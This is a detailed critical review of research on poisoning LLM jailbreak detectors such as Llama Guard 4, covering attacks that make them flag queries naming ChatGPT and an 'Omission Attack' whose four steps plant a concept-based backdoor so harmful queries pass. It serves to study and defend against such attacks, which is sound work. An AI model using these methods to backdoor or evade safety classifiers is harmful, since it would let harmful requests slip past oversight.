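| Batch size 16 | ChatGPT | 95% | below 12% |
| Batch size 8 | Gemini | 98% | Claude 47%, ChatGPT 56% |
| Batch size 8 | Claude | 97% | 30% to 43% |
| WildChat queries with the name added | ChatGPT | 98% | Claude 19% |
| Synthetic queries unrelated to WildChat | ChatGPT | close to 100% | Claude 48% |
| Simple queries that mention the name | ChatGPT | 98% | Claude 70% |

The first three rows are from experiments that differed in batch size, and the last three are from a comparison of ways to write the poison. With a batch size of 8, the poisoned detectors still flagged less than 1% of ordinary WildChat queries.

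A language model wrote the test queries because few real queries mention these names. Huang and colleagues point out that these generated queries resemble each other more than real ones do, and that many questions about one assistant would make as much sense about another. The test may therefore overstate how far the effect spreads to other names. It may also overstate the attack's success on the targeted name, because real users mention ChatGPT in more varied ways.

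A narrow attack of this kind would hardly change a detector's overall false positive rate. If one query in 10,000 mentions a certain company and the detector flags every such query, the rate rises by 0.01 percentage points.

### Why poison from the same source has a narrower effect

In the comparison, the attack spread least when the attacker added the name to real WildChat queries. The defender's safe samples also came from WildChat, so the training set contained two groups of very similar queries, one labelled safe and one labelled unsafe, and the name was the main difference between them.

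Suppose a tenth of WildChat queries ask for help with code. At a poisoning rate of 1%, roughly 300 of the safe samples and 6 of the poisoned ones would be about code. If the detector flagged questions about code as jailbreaks, it would get 6 samples right and 300 wrong. The same is true of every other topic or style that the two groups share. But the name "ChatGPT" occurs in all 60 poisoned samples and in few or none of the safe ones, so the detector can fit the poisoned samples by responding to the name, with almost no errors on the safe ones.

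Synthetic queries about ChatGPT differ from the safe samples in more ways. They may have a more uniform style, and most are about using an AI assistant. Few safe samples have these features, so the detector can learn them as signs of a jailbreak too. Queries about Claude share these features, which would explain why the detector flagged 48% of them instead of 19%.

An attacker who wants a narrow effect therefore has to know what the defender's safe samples look like. That was easy in the experiment because WildChat is public. If a company trained its detector on private conversations, its safe samples would be harder to imitate, and the attack might then have a broader effect and be easier to notice.

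### Ordinary queries

Huang and colleagues also tried to make the detector flag harmless queries in general. An attacker might do this to make the detector unusable, or to push the defender into raising its threshold so that more jailbreaks get through. As in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the attacker tries to affect as many harmless inputs as possible. He picks common three-word phrases from WildChat, each appearing in some conversations that contain none of the earlier phrases, and tailors his harmless examples to these phrases.

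At a poisoning rate of 5%, the detector flagged 39% to 50% of harmless queries in four test sets. Two of the sets came from WildChat, one from another collection of real conversations, and one from a set of harmless requests that can look dangerous. A detector retrained without poison flagged 0.8% to 3.2%. The paper's introduction gives a much higher figure, up to 88% at a poisoning rate of 1%, without identifying the test. The lower figures are safer to rely on because they come from named test sets and can be compared with results from the unpoisoned detector.

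Either figure would be far too high for practical use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier detection system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its use. A rate of 39% is about a hundred times that refusal rate.

This attack's success is surprising. At a rate of 5%, the training set contains about 300 poisoned WildChat queries and 3,000 safe ones, so a detector that couldn't tell them apart should treat such queries as safe. The attack may have worked partly because the researchers trained the detector until it flagged at least 90% of held-out samples from each jailbreak method, including poisoned ones. As they describe it, this check contained only samples labelled unsafe, so a detector that flagged too much would still pass.

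They also don't mention the last step of Rapid Response, in which the defender adjusts the threshold to restore the old refusal rate. With that step, the detector would flag fewer ordinary queries but probably miss more jailbreaks, which is one of the attacker's goals. The step would do little against an attack on one name or subject, because few of the queries used to set the threshold would contain that name or subject.

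An attack can also target a whole type of task. When the poisoned samples were programming problems from a public test called SWE-bench Verified, the detector flagged 100% of such problems and 0% of WildChat queries.

### Without control of the generating model

These results depend on the attacker's control over what the generating model writes. Huang and colleagues tested simpler versions of the attack on names, in which the attacker only added the name or harmless text to his jailbreaks and the generating model wrote variants as usual. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the detector flagged 9.5% of harmless queries about ChatGPT, 6% of those about Claude and 8.5% of those about Gemini. With the full attack, it flagged at least 95%.

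This may be partly because some variants leave out the name, since the model is supposed to copy a jailbreak's strategy and not its details. But even if every variant contained the name, the detector would be unlikely to learn it, because it adds almost no useful information. The samples are real jailbreaks, correctly labelled "unsafe", and the detector can learn to recognise them from the other 940 or so PAIR samples. Similarly, a trigger on a correctly labelled picture of a bird adds little for an image classifier.

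## A jailbreak detector made to pass harmful queries

In the attacks on formats, subjects and names, the detector learned to treat something harmless as a sign of a jailbreak. The second half of *Rapid Poison* covers the opposite error. The attacker has the same access as before, but he now wants the detector to pass harmful queries that contain a feature he chooses. Everything he gets into the training set still receives the label "unsafe".

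The attacker can't add the feature to his samples, because the detector would learn to flag it. Instead, he takes harmless queries that contain the feature, removes it, and gets the edited queries into the training set. Huang and colleagues call this the Omission Attack. Poisoning 1% of the training set this way made a detector miss up to 98% of plainly harmful queries.

### How the attack works

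The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a concept, meaning a feature that a language model can recognise in many wordings, such as references to one fictional world.
2. He collects harmless queries that contain the concept and removes it from them.
3. He gets these stripped queries into the training set, where the defender labels them as unsafe.
4. After the defender has retrained the detector, the attacker includes the concept in a harmful query, and the detector is more likely to pass it.

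Suppose a user asks for a short story about two characters from a well-known book. Removing the names leaves a request for a short story about two people. This request is still harmless, but the detector trains on it as an example of a jailbreak.

The attack also works on jailbreaks from the same round of training. Rapid Response retrains the detector to recognise these jailbreaks, and the attack partly undoes this for anyone who knows the concept.

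Huang and colleagues expected concepts to be vulnerable if they are common in the text that language models first learn from, even if they are rare in the detector's training set. They tested three: requests about generative AI tools such as image generators, requests for a human-like writing style, and references to Harry Potter. They removed the first two from queries by deleting a recurring phrase. References to Harry Potter vary too much for that, so they used a language model to remove them while keeping the rest of each query coherent.

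The detector was again Llama Guard 4, and the poisoning rate was again 1%, or about 60 of 6,000 training samples.

### Results on plainly harmful queries

The first test used 100 queries from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests that don't use any jailbreak technique. The poisoned detectors missed most of them when the concept was present:

| Concept | Safe training samples with the concept | False negatives | False negatives with an unseen paraphrase |
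|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI tools | common, no count given | 96% | 98% |
| Human-like writing style | 8 | 73% | 98% |
| Harry Potter | at most 3 | 87% | not reported |

Adding harmless text to a harmful query could make even an unpoisoned detector less suspicious, so the results need to be compared with those of an unpoisoned detector on the same text. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for all three concepts. In the Harry Potter test, the unpoisoned detector missed 6% of the queries, so poisoning accounts for nearly all of the 87%. For the other two concepts, they show the unpoisoned results only in charts, without exact figures.

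With 100 queries, a rate of 87% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The difference between 96% and 98% is two queries, too few to show that the paraphrase worked better.

### Results on jailbreaks

The other tests used 150 jailbreaks from each of up to three methods. Besides PAIR, the methods were Crescendo, which approaches the harmful request gradually over several messages, and Cipher, which encodes it. The attack was less effective in these tests, and its success varied a lot.

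With the original writing-style phrase, the detector missed 22% to 66% of the PAIR and Crescendo jailbreaks but none of the Cipher ones. Huang and colleagues summarise this as 22% to 66% across jailbreak methods, leaving out the Cipher result. With the paraphrase, the detector missed 41% to 67% of the jailbreaks, including 41% of the Cipher ones. With references to Harry Potter, it missed 83 of 150 PAIR jailbreaks (55%), while an unpoisoned detector caught them all.

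Jailbreaks are probably harder to get past the detector than plainly harmful queries because it has just trained on about a thousand samples from each jailbreak method. It has learned many signs of these jailbreaks, which the concept has to outweigh. Plainly harmful queries contain few of these signs.

Huang and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier workshop version that their attacks "flip nearly all target labels". In the conference abstract, they call the effect substantial and only in some cases near-complete. This fits the results much better, since the false negative rates for the writing-style concept alone range from 0% to 98%.

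A false negative in these tests means only that the detector passed a query. Huang and colleagues don't report whether a language model would then have given a harmful answer. This matters most for the Harry Potter test on PAIR jailbreaks, where adding the concept changed the text considerably. One altered jailbreak printed in the paper became so fictional that an answer might be of little use to anyone who wanted to cause harm, so passing it may not be a mistake. However, the unpoisoned detector flagged all 150 altered jailbreaks, so the poisoning did change how the detector classified them.

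### A concept or a phrase

Huang and colleagues argue that the detector learned the concept and not just a string of words, because paraphrases that never appeared in training also worked. Their evidence for generative AI tools is weaker than it looks, because the paraphrase names a different tool but opens with almost the same words as the original phrase. A detector that responded only to those words would also have passed the paraphrase.

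The paraphrase of the writing-style request is a better test because it shares few words with the original. It was also more effective, raising the false negative rate on plainly harmful queries from 73% to 98%. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to its length, which is about four times that of the original.

It is also less surprising that paraphrases work in this attack than in an ordinary backdoor, where every poisoned sample contains the trigger. Here the attacker deleted the phrase from the poisoned samples, and only eight safe samples contained the writing-style phrase. The original phrase was therefore almost as rare in the detector's training data as the paraphrase.

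Another test compared two ways of referring to Harry Potter in PAIR jailbreaks. When the researchers inserted only the characters' names, the poisoned detector missed 14.7% of the jailbreaks, compared with 5.3% for the unpoisoned one. When the references formed a coherent part of the text, the poisoned detector missed 55.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor depends on how the detector processes the context rather than on a simple association with certain words.

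This conclusion holds only in part. In the test on plainly harmful queries, the detector missed 87% even though the references to the books were unrelated to the queries. Coherence seems to matter for jailbreaks but not for simpler requests.

### Which text lowers the detector's suspicion

Huang and colleagues tested whether adding any text to a query would make the detector poisoned with the generative AI concept more likely to pass it. Using the detector's internal activity instead of its final predictions, they compared harmful queries that contained the concept with the same queries plus a random string of equal length. The concept moved the detector's internal representation of the queries towards that of harmless ones, but the random string did not.

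A random string is an easy comparison, though, because it doesn't resemble anything a user would normally write. The paper doesn't report a harder test with a different harmless concept, such as adding references to Harry Potter to queries for the detector poisoned with the generative AI concept. If those references also made the detector less likely to flag the queries, the attack would have trained it to treat harmless-looking additions in general as signs that a query is safe.

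It also leaves open which property of the poisoned samples causes the effect. According to the abstract, the classifier comes to associate a concept with safety when it trains on unsafe samples that lack the concept. But that absence alone can't be enough. Few jailbreaks mention Harry Potter, so the unpoisoned detector had presumably also trained on some 3,000 unsafe samples, almost all of which lacked the concept, and it still caught 94% of the harmful queries in the Harry Potter test.

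A short calculation points the same way. At most 3 of the 3,000 safe training samples, or 0.1%, mentioned Harry Potter. If an attacker picked 60 harmless queries at random from the same source, the chance that none of them mentioned Harry Potter would be about

0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 94%

A random selection would therefore usually lack the concept too, even if nobody removed it. The attacker's samples differ because each once contained the concept and still has the text that surrounded it. Unlike ordinary unsafe samples, they are harmless.

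Another experiment, which Huang and colleagues also don't report, could show which difference matters. They could poison a detector with 60 harmless queries that never contained the concept, then test it on harmful queries that do. If the false negative rate stayed near 6%, removing the concept would be essential to the attack. If it rose to 87%, the attacker could skip that step, and the name "Omission Attack" would be misleading.

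### A caption that reverses the attack

Huang and colleagues contradict themselves about what the detector trains on. In the caption to an example jailbreak that contains Harry Potter references, they write that they used such text during poisoning to teach the classifier that Harry Potter content is unsafe. In the main text, they remove these references from the training samples and use jailbreaks with references only to test the finished detector. Their workshop version has the same caption, so at least one revision did not fix the contradiction.

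The results support the main text. The false negative rate rose from 6% to 87%, whereas a detector trained on Harry Potter references labelled "unsafe" should have become more likely to flag them, just as the detectors in the attacks on names learned to flag "ChatGPT". The caption is probably a mistake, but a reader who relied on it would think the attack adds the concept to the training samples.

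### Other routes into the training set

In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned only PAIR jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues repeated the test of the generative AI concept with poisoned Cipher jailbreaks, still at a rate of 1%. With the original phrase, the detector missed 91% of plainly harmful queries and 74% of PAIR jailbreaks. With the paraphrase, the results were:

| Test set | False negatives |
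|---|---|
| Plainly harmful queries | 89% |
| PAIR | 66% |
| Cipher | 50% |
| Crescendo | 18% |

The attacker can therefore use more than one jailbreak method to get the samples in. The attack also makes the detector miss jailbreaks from methods other than the one the attacker poisoned, since the false negative rate was higher for PAIR than for Cipher.

The researchers then skipped the generating model and put the stripped queries straight into the training set. The attacker they describe couldn't do this, because he can only submit jailbreaks. But the test shows whether the effect comes from the stripped queries themselves or from something the generating model does to them.

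The backdoor still worked, but with a different pattern of errors. For the generative AI concept, the false negative rate was 94% to 100% on the three jailbreak methods but only 62% to 63% on plainly harmful queries, where it had been 96% to 98% through Rapid Response.

The number of poisoned samples doesn't explain this difference. Direct poisoning probably put more stripped queries into the training set, because the generating model doesn't always write what the attacker wants. That could explain why more jailbreaks got through, but not why fewer plainly harmful queries did. Huang and colleagues suggest that the attack is particularly effective against the jailbreak methods Rapid Response is designed to adapt to, but they don't test this. They report one number for each setting, so some of the difference may also be due to chance in training.

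### A much smaller detector

All these results are for Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. The researchers also attacked Prompt Guard 2, another detector from Meta, which has 86 million. A model this small might not have learned enough about a concept for the attack to work.

Direct poisoning created a backdoor in the smaller detector too, so the weakness isn't limited to large language models. Poisoning through Rapid Response was less successful. In the workshop version, Huang and colleagues explain that it worked only on Crescendo jailbreaks, while direct poisoning still caused large increases in false negatives. The conference version has the chart but not this explanation, so a reader could easily miss how much weaker the realistic attack was.

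### Harmless text with the label "unsafe"

Huang and colleagues describe their setting as one without label poisoning. This is true of the attacker's actions, since he submits jailbreaks and the defender chooses every label. But the stripped queries that reach the training set are harmless and labeled "unsafe".

The Omission Attack is therefore clean-label in NIST's broad sense but not in Shafahi and colleagues' strict sense, which also requires labels that look correct to an expert. The red herring attack on worm signatures was clean-label in both senses.

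The wrong labels probably make the attack stronger, because mislabelled samples influence training more than correctly labelled ones, as they did in the attacks on image classifiers.

A strict clean-label version would use genuinely harmful queries from which the attacker had removed the concept. These would closely resemble the ordinary jailbreaks in the training set, most of which already lack the concept, so 60 more would probably have little effect. Huang and colleagues don't test this version.

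The attack could also be discovered if the poisoned detector flags harmless queries. Like the detectors in the previous attacks, it trained on about 60 harmless queries labeled as jailbreaks, so it may flag other harmless queries of the same kind. The paper gives no false positive rates for the detectors in these experiments. Measurements of internal activity are somewhat reassuring for the attacker, because the detector still represented ordinary harmless queries as safe, but they covered only one of the three concepts.

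### How new the attack is

Huang and colleagues make two claims about novelty. The first is that earlier work had not explored an attacker limited to the unsafe class. This may well be true of jailbreak detectors, but it is wrong for classifiers in general, as the 2006 red herring attack by Newsome and colleagues shows. Huang and colleagues cite neither this work nor the attacks on SpamBayes.

The second claim is more specific. Huang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied this type of backdoor before. This claim holds up much better, because the red herring attack works in the opposite direction:

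| | Red herring attack | Omission Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe training samples** | Contain an added feature | Lack a feature that the attacker removed |
| **Later attacks pass if they** | Lack the feature | Contain the feature |
| **Labels of the poisoned samples** | Correct | Wrong |
| **Share of the unsafe class the attacker needs** | All of it, or all of one group | About 2% in the experiments |

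The last row probably shows the most important practical difference. The method in *Unlearnable Examples* also needed nearly all of the affected class, but the Omission Attack worked even though about 98% of the unsafe samples were ordinary jailbreaks.

The image attack by Barni and colleagues also relied on the presence of a signal, but using it against a jailbreak detector would require access to the safe samples, which the attacker in *Rapid Poison* doesn't have.

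### When the attack works

According to Huang and colleagues, the attack works best when the concept is coherent and the model can recognise it. The attacker must also be able to remove the concept cleanly from the training samples and later include it naturally, which is easiest if a common phrase expresses it. They find the attack weaker when the concept doesn't fit the harmful query or is hard to express briefly.

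These conditions are plausible, but they rest on only three concepts, all of which worked at least partly, and the paper describes none that failed altogether. The writing-style phrase got 0% of Cipher jailbreaks through, while its paraphrase got 41% through. Both ask for natural prose, so the poor fit between that request and a message in code doesn't seem to explain the 0% result. The paraphrase was also the longer of the two, so a short expression isn't always an advantage.

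The attacker also needs reliable control over the output of the model that generates the training samples, because the concept has to stay out of them. If the model instead wrote ordinary variants of his jailbreak, the training set would just contain a few more correctly labelled jailbreaks. The attacks on names were much weaker without this control, but Huang and colleagues report no such comparison for the Omission Attack.

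The attacker also needs suitable harmless queries. In the experiments, these came from WildChat, as did the defender's safe samples. The tests with names showed that the source of the poison can strongly affect what a detector learns, but Huang and colleagues didn't try the Omission Attack with queries from another source. A company that keeps its safe samples private might be harder to attack, or the attack might work just as well with any realistic queries about the concept.

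## How a classifier learns from what is missing

Although almost no jailbreaks refer to Harry Potter, an ordinary detector doesn't treat such references as a sign of safety, but one poisoned by the Omission Attack does. A classifier with three features can reproduce this change and show which training samples cause it. This example is simple enough to check by hand and is not meant as a model of Llama Guard 4.

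### A detector with three features

Three features describe each query, and each is either 0 or 1:

- **H (harm):** the query asks for something harmful.
- **T (leftover context):** the query contains the text that remains when an attacker removes the concept from a harmless query, such as a request for a story about two school friends.
- **C (concept):** the query refers to Harry Potter.

The detector gives each feature a weight and computes

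score = w_H·H + w_T·T + w_C·C + b

where b is a constant, called the bias. It flags a query if the score is positive. Training follows the maximum-margin rule: every unsafe sample must score at least +1 and every safe sample at most −1. Of all the weights that achieve this, training picks those with the smallest sum of squares.

The clean training set has three samples, written as (H, T, C):

- (0, 0, 0), an ordinary harmless query, labelled safe
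- (0, 1, 1), a harmless request for a Harry Potter story, labelled safe
- (1, 0, 0), an ordinary jailbreak, labelled unsafe

The first sample requires b to be at most −1, so the jailbreak can reach +1 only if w_H is at least 2. The smallest weights that work are (2, 0, 0), with a bias of −1. A harmful query that mentions Harry Potter, (1, 0, 1), scores 2 − 1 = +1, so the detector flags it.

Now the attacker gets one stripped query, (0, 1, 0), into the training set, labeled "unsafe". This query has to score at least +1, so w_T must be at least 2. But the harmless Harry Potter request also contains T and still has to score at most −1, so w_C has to fall to −2. The weights become (2, 2, −2), and the harmful query with the concept scores 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the detector passes it.

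| Training set | Weights for H, T, C | Harm alone | Harm with C | T alone (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (2, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| With the stripped query | (2, 2, −2) | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| With one unsafe sample that contains C as well | (4, 2, −2) | +3 | +1 | +1 |

Testing the poisoned detector on ordinary jailbreaks would not reveal the attack, because harm alone still scores +1. The last row adds (1, 0, 1) to the training set with the label "unsafe". Training then has to raise w_H to 4, so the detector catches the query again. The harmless leftover context scores +1 in both poisoned versions, so the attack also causes false positives.

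### Which sample lowers the weight

The stripped query doesn't lower the concept's weight by itself. If training proceeds in small steps, each sample changes w_C in proportion to

∂ℓ/∂w_C = (∂ℓ/∂score) · C

When a sample lacks the concept, C is 0, so the whole expression is 0. The stripped query can therefore raise only w_T and b. Raising them makes the harmless Harry Potter request score too high, and training corrects this by lowering the weights of the request's features, including w_C.

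So the attack also needs a safe sample that contains both the context and the concept. Without (0, 1, 1) in the training set, the poisoned weights would be (2, 2, 0), and mentioning Harry Potter would not change the score. The attacker can't write to the safe class, so in this example he relies on the defender having put such a sample there.

The same calculation explains why ordinary jailbreaks don't have this effect. They also lack the concept, but their harmfulness already accounts for their label, so training doesn't need to raise w_T to fit them.

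### Why a red herring needs the whole class

The red herring attack on worm signatures also exploits a missing feature, but it works differently in a linear classifier. Suppose the attacker puts a useless token, R, into every worm, and the classifier trains on two samples, written as (H, R): (0, 0), labelled safe, and (1, 1), labelled unsafe. The two features always occur together, so training gives each a weight of 1, with a bias of −1. A worm without R scores 0, exactly on the boundary.

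More red herrings help the attacker. With k of them, each feature gets a weight of 2/(k + 1), and a worm without any red herrings scores

2/(k + 1) − 1

A worm without red herrings scores −0.33 if the unsafe training samples contained two red herrings, and about −0.995 if they contained 400. But adding a single unsafe sample without red herrings to the training data removes this effect, because that sample can reach +1 only if w_H is at least 2. The other weights then drop to zero, and every worm scores +1 again.

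A red herring makes the classifier rely partly on an irrelevant feature to identify attacks, but it can learn from any ordinary attack in the training set that harm is enough without that feature. The Omission Attack leaves the weight of harm unchanged and makes the concept count toward a safe label. Ordinary jailbreaks can't correct this because they don't contain the concept. In the example, the defender could add thousands more copies of (1, 0, 0) without changing any weight. The defender would need harmful queries that contain the concept, and is unlikely to have many unless attackers already use it. This is why omission can work when the attacker writes 2% of the unsafe class, while a red herring has to be in all of it.

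### How many stripped queries it takes

The maximum-margin rule fits every sample perfectly, so one stripped query has as much effect as 60. Most training instead weighs errors against the size of the weights, as in the formula Σ ℓ + λρ at the start. To put this into the example, let the penalty for a sample be the number of points by which it misses its target of +1 or −1, and let ρ be half the sum of the squared weights. Suppose there are m copies of the stripped query and so many clean samples that training has to fit all of those. The weights are then (2, a, −a), and training chooses a to minimise

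m(2 − a) + λa²

The solution is a = m/(2λ), capped at 2. The harmful query with the concept scores 1 − a, so the detector passes it once m exceeds 2λ. If λ is 10, the attacker needs more than 20 stripped queries. The number of ordinary jailbreaks doesn't appear in the formula.

A linear classifier can even learn a backdoor from a single sample, as Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved under certain conditions. They make up for the small number by making the sample very strong. In the notation used here, its length r must satisfy

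r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4λ))

where n is the number of training samples, R is the greatest length a clean sample can have, and τ limits how closely the poisoned sample may align with any clean one. If it is at right angles to all of them, τ is 0 and r only has to exceed √λ. With 6,000 samples, a τ of 0.1 and a small λ, r has to be about 600 times R. On real datasets, much weaker samples were enough.

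The proof doesn't cover the Omission Attack. In the proof, the attacker chooses the label and the trigger makes the classifier predict that same label, which is easier than making it predict a different one. The attacker also needs features that can take very large values, whereas in the three-feature example a query either mentions Harry Potter or doesn't.

### Where the example falls short

Real training data would contain harmless requests for stories that never mentioned Harry Potter. In the example, such a request would be (0, 1, 0) with the label "safe", differing from the poisoned sample only in its label. No weights could fit both, and if the safe copies outnumbered the poisoned ones, the poison would mostly have no effect. A large language model can represent far more detail than three features, so it may find differences between the two groups, but the example can't show which ones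 it uses.

The second problem concerns safe samples that contain the concept. The Harry Potter experiment had at most three, and it isn't obvious that so few could produce such a strong effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that the concept appeared only in safe text, either in the detector's benign training data or in the much larger body of text on which the underlying language model was first trained. The concept then becomes a sign of safety because it is missing from poisoned samples that otherwise look similar.

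This is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't test it separately. The text a language model is first trained on usually has no "safe" or "unsafe" labels, so the model can learn from it only that Harry Potter tends to appear alongside harmless content. Llama Guard 4 was already a safety classifier before this retraining, and its earlier training may have linked popular fiction with the safe label. A test could use a newly invented fictional world, which the model couldn't have seen before. If the attack failed for that world but worked for Harry Potter, the explanation would be much more convincing.

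One prediction from the example is wrong. A harmful query with both the concept and its usual context, (1, 1, 1), scores 2 + 2 − 2 − 1 = +1, so the detector should catch it. Including Harry Potter in a jailbreak as part of a story should therefore work less well than inserting the names alone, but in the experiments on PAIR jailbreaks it worked much better.

### Neurons that respond to absence

A negative weight on a concept is common in neural networks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call the resulting behaviour an "encoded absence". A neuron encodes the absence of a concept in the context of an input x if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation:

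f(x with the concept) < f(x without the concept)

A neuron can be active when a concept is missing if it has a negative connection from a neuron that detects the concept and a source of positive activation, which can be another concept or the bias. In the poisoned three-feature detector, C has the negative weight and T supplies the positive activation for the stripped query, so the detector flags the context only when the concept is absent.

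Hesse and colleagues showed that a small network can learn this arrangement from data. They generated 20,000 images with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels each and added one green pixel to half of them. They then trained a two-layer network to detect whether the green pixel was present. Its output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to the channel that responded to red and blue and a negative connection to the channel that responded to green. Training didn't always succeed, so these weights come from the best of five runs.

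For larger networks, they took the 100 images that activated each neuron or channel most strongly, pasted a small patch into a corner of each, and measured the activation again. The patch was either random or one of those that activated the channel least. The average activations were:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Channels or neurons with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
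| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 512 of 512 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 2,036 of 2,048 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | 615 of 768 |

The last column is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose patches that produced low activations, and almost any neuron with some negative connections has patterns that suppress it. The effect on the network's predictions is more informative. Pasting eight least activating patches into an image changed ResNet-50's prediction 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches, but many of the least activating patches also contained evidence for another class. When the researchers allowed patches only to suppress neurons, the figures fell to 8.2% for the least activating patches and 3.5% for random ones. Missing concepts do affect predictions, but the effect in this test was small.

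A further experiment is closer to the Omission Attack. Hesse and colleagues trained a network to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones and added a colourful patch to every benign training image. They then tried to stop the network from using the patch, first by penalising it for treating the patch as evidence of a benign lesion, and then by also penalising it for treating the patch as evidence against a malignant one. Accuracy on test images was:

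| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on every benign image | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| First penalty | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Both penalties | 74% | 88% | 43% |

Without penalties, the network classified every malignant lesion with a patch as benign. A network trained without patches classified 77% of malignant lesions correctly. After the first penalty, the network mostly no longer needed a patch to recognise benign lesions, but it still ruled out malignancy when a patch was present.

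In the skin lesion experiment, every unsafe training image lacked a feature that later made the network pass unsafe inputs. Every safe image had that feature, so the network had overwhelming evidence that it indicated a safe image. The Harry Potter attack, however, worked with at most three safe examples, and the skin lesion experiment does not explain why. Hesse and colleagues studied only image classifiers and left language models to future work.

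Their work suggests why such a rule is hard to notice. Common methods for explaining a prediction highlight the parts of the input that contributed to it, and a missing concept isn't part of the input. Someone who examined why a detector flagged a stripped query would see only the leftover context. To find the negative weight, they would have to examine the "unsafe" score of a query that contains the concept.

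### Where the poisoned detector changes its answer

Huang and colleagues looked inside the Llama Guard 4 detector they had poisoned with the generative AI concept. They wanted to know whether the attack changed how the detector represented a query or only the last step, which turns that representation into an answer.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Let h_ℓ(x) be the numbers at layer ℓ for the last token of query x. For each layer, the researchers averaged these over a set of unsafe queries and over a set of safe ones, and took the difference:

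r_ℓ = mean of h_ℓ over unsafe queries − mean of h_ℓ over safe queries

They scaled r_ℓ to length 1 and projected each test query onto it. A positive projection means the detector represents the query as unsafe, and a negative one means safe.

The earlier comparison between the concept and a random string used these projections and also included harmless queries and unaltered harmful ones. All four groups looked the same in the early and middle layers. They separated only from about layer 30, where the queries with the concept became negative, moving part of the way towards the harmless queries, while the other harmful queries stayed clearly positive.

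The concept therefore affects more than the final step, but the measurement shows fairly little beyond that. The poisoned detector passed nearly all plainly harmful queries with this concept, so its last layers were bound to represent many of them as safe. The early layers are no more informative, because the projection couldn't separate harmful queries from harmless ones there. Layer 30 is thus the first place this method could have detected a change, and the detector may have recognised the concept much earlier.

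Research on a different kind of backdoor shows that this can happen. Gaperon is a family of language models whose developers trained them to switch from English to French or German after certain trigger words. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that information about the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of one of these models. The model combined the trigger words in layers 3 to 7. For most of the middle and later layers, a simple classifier trained to recognise French in the model's activity still classified the text as English, and it detected French again only at the end. Disrupting the last trigger token at any layer stopped the switch, which shows that the signal was present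 throughout.

Kulumba and colleagues also warn that raw projections in late layers can be misleading, because representations there tend to look alike regardless of the text. They rely instead on interventions, in which they change the model's activity at one point and check whether its output changes.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found that a feature in the same models can reliably detect a trigger but have little or no influence on the output. When they switched off trigger-related features in layer 15, the share of prompts that caused a switch to French fell by up to 79 percentage points. In layer 26, some features still detected the trigger well, but switching them off lowered the share by no more than 6 points. Features in late layers can simply reflect an output that earlier layers have already determined.

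The projection in *Rapid Poison* may do the same. Gaperon's triggers were present in the training data, unlike the removed concepts, so researchers can't apply its layer numbers to Llama Guard. But they could use the same kind of intervention, removing the concept's effect at one layer after another to see when the detector starts to flag the query again.

### A concept or its words

When the detector passes a query about Harry Potter, it may be recognising the fictional world or responding to a few names. Huang and colleagues argue for the first, mainly because the attack on PAIR jailbreaks succeeded 55.3% of the time when a language model wove Harry Potter into them, but only 14.7% when the researchers just inserted the names. After subtracting the unpoisoned detector's own misses, poisoning added 55 percentage points for the woven versions and 9 for the inserted names, a difference far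 too large to be chance.

However, the two versions differ in more than coherence. In the example printed in the paper, the language model connected the names with a plot, but it also turned the jailbreak into an official memo, added institutions from the books and reworded the original request. The rewritten jailbreaks may therefore contain more references to Harry Potter and fewer of the signs of PAIR that the detector had learned to recognise.

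A linear score shows how this could produce the same pattern even if the classifier hasn't learned the concept. Suppose a plainly harmful query scores +1, a PAIR jailbreak scores +3 because of its additional signs, and poisoning makes the names alone subtract 2. Suppose also that rewriting a jailbreak removes signs worth 1.5 points.

| Query | Unpoisoned | Poisoned, with the names |
|---|---|---|
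| Plainly harmful | +1 | −1 (passes) |
| PAIR jailbreak, names inserted | +3 | +1 |
| PAIR jailbreak, rewritten | +1.5 | −0.5 (passes) |

This matches the direction of all the results, including the 87% of plainly harmful queries that got through with an unrelated sentence about the characters. The numbers are invented, so they don't show that the detector works this way, only that the comparison between 55.3% and 14.7% can't rule it out.

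The paraphrase of the writing-style request is still the best evidence that the detector does more than match words. But it may have been responding to any polite instruction about style.

A detector can understand concepts and use shortcuts at the same time, although Huang and colleagues contrast the two. It may recognise Harry Potter in any wording and still be using a shortcut, because the books have nothing to do with whether a request is harmful.

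Two changes to the rewritten jailbreaks would better distinguish the explanations. Researchers could replace only the names and places with invented ones. If the detector still passed the jailbreaks, it would be responding to the fictional style or the missing PAIR signs, not to Harry Potter. They could also remove every name but keep the plot recognisable. If the false negative rate stayed near 55% without names but fell sharply with invented ones, the detector would have learned the concept.

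## What protects a detector whose unsafe samples come from attackers

A defender can try to stop these attacks without knowing exactly what the detector would learn from them. The defender can screen the submitted jailbreaks, choose a generating model that is harder to manipulate, check or balance the training data, and test the retrained detector before using it.

### Screening the submitted jailbreaks

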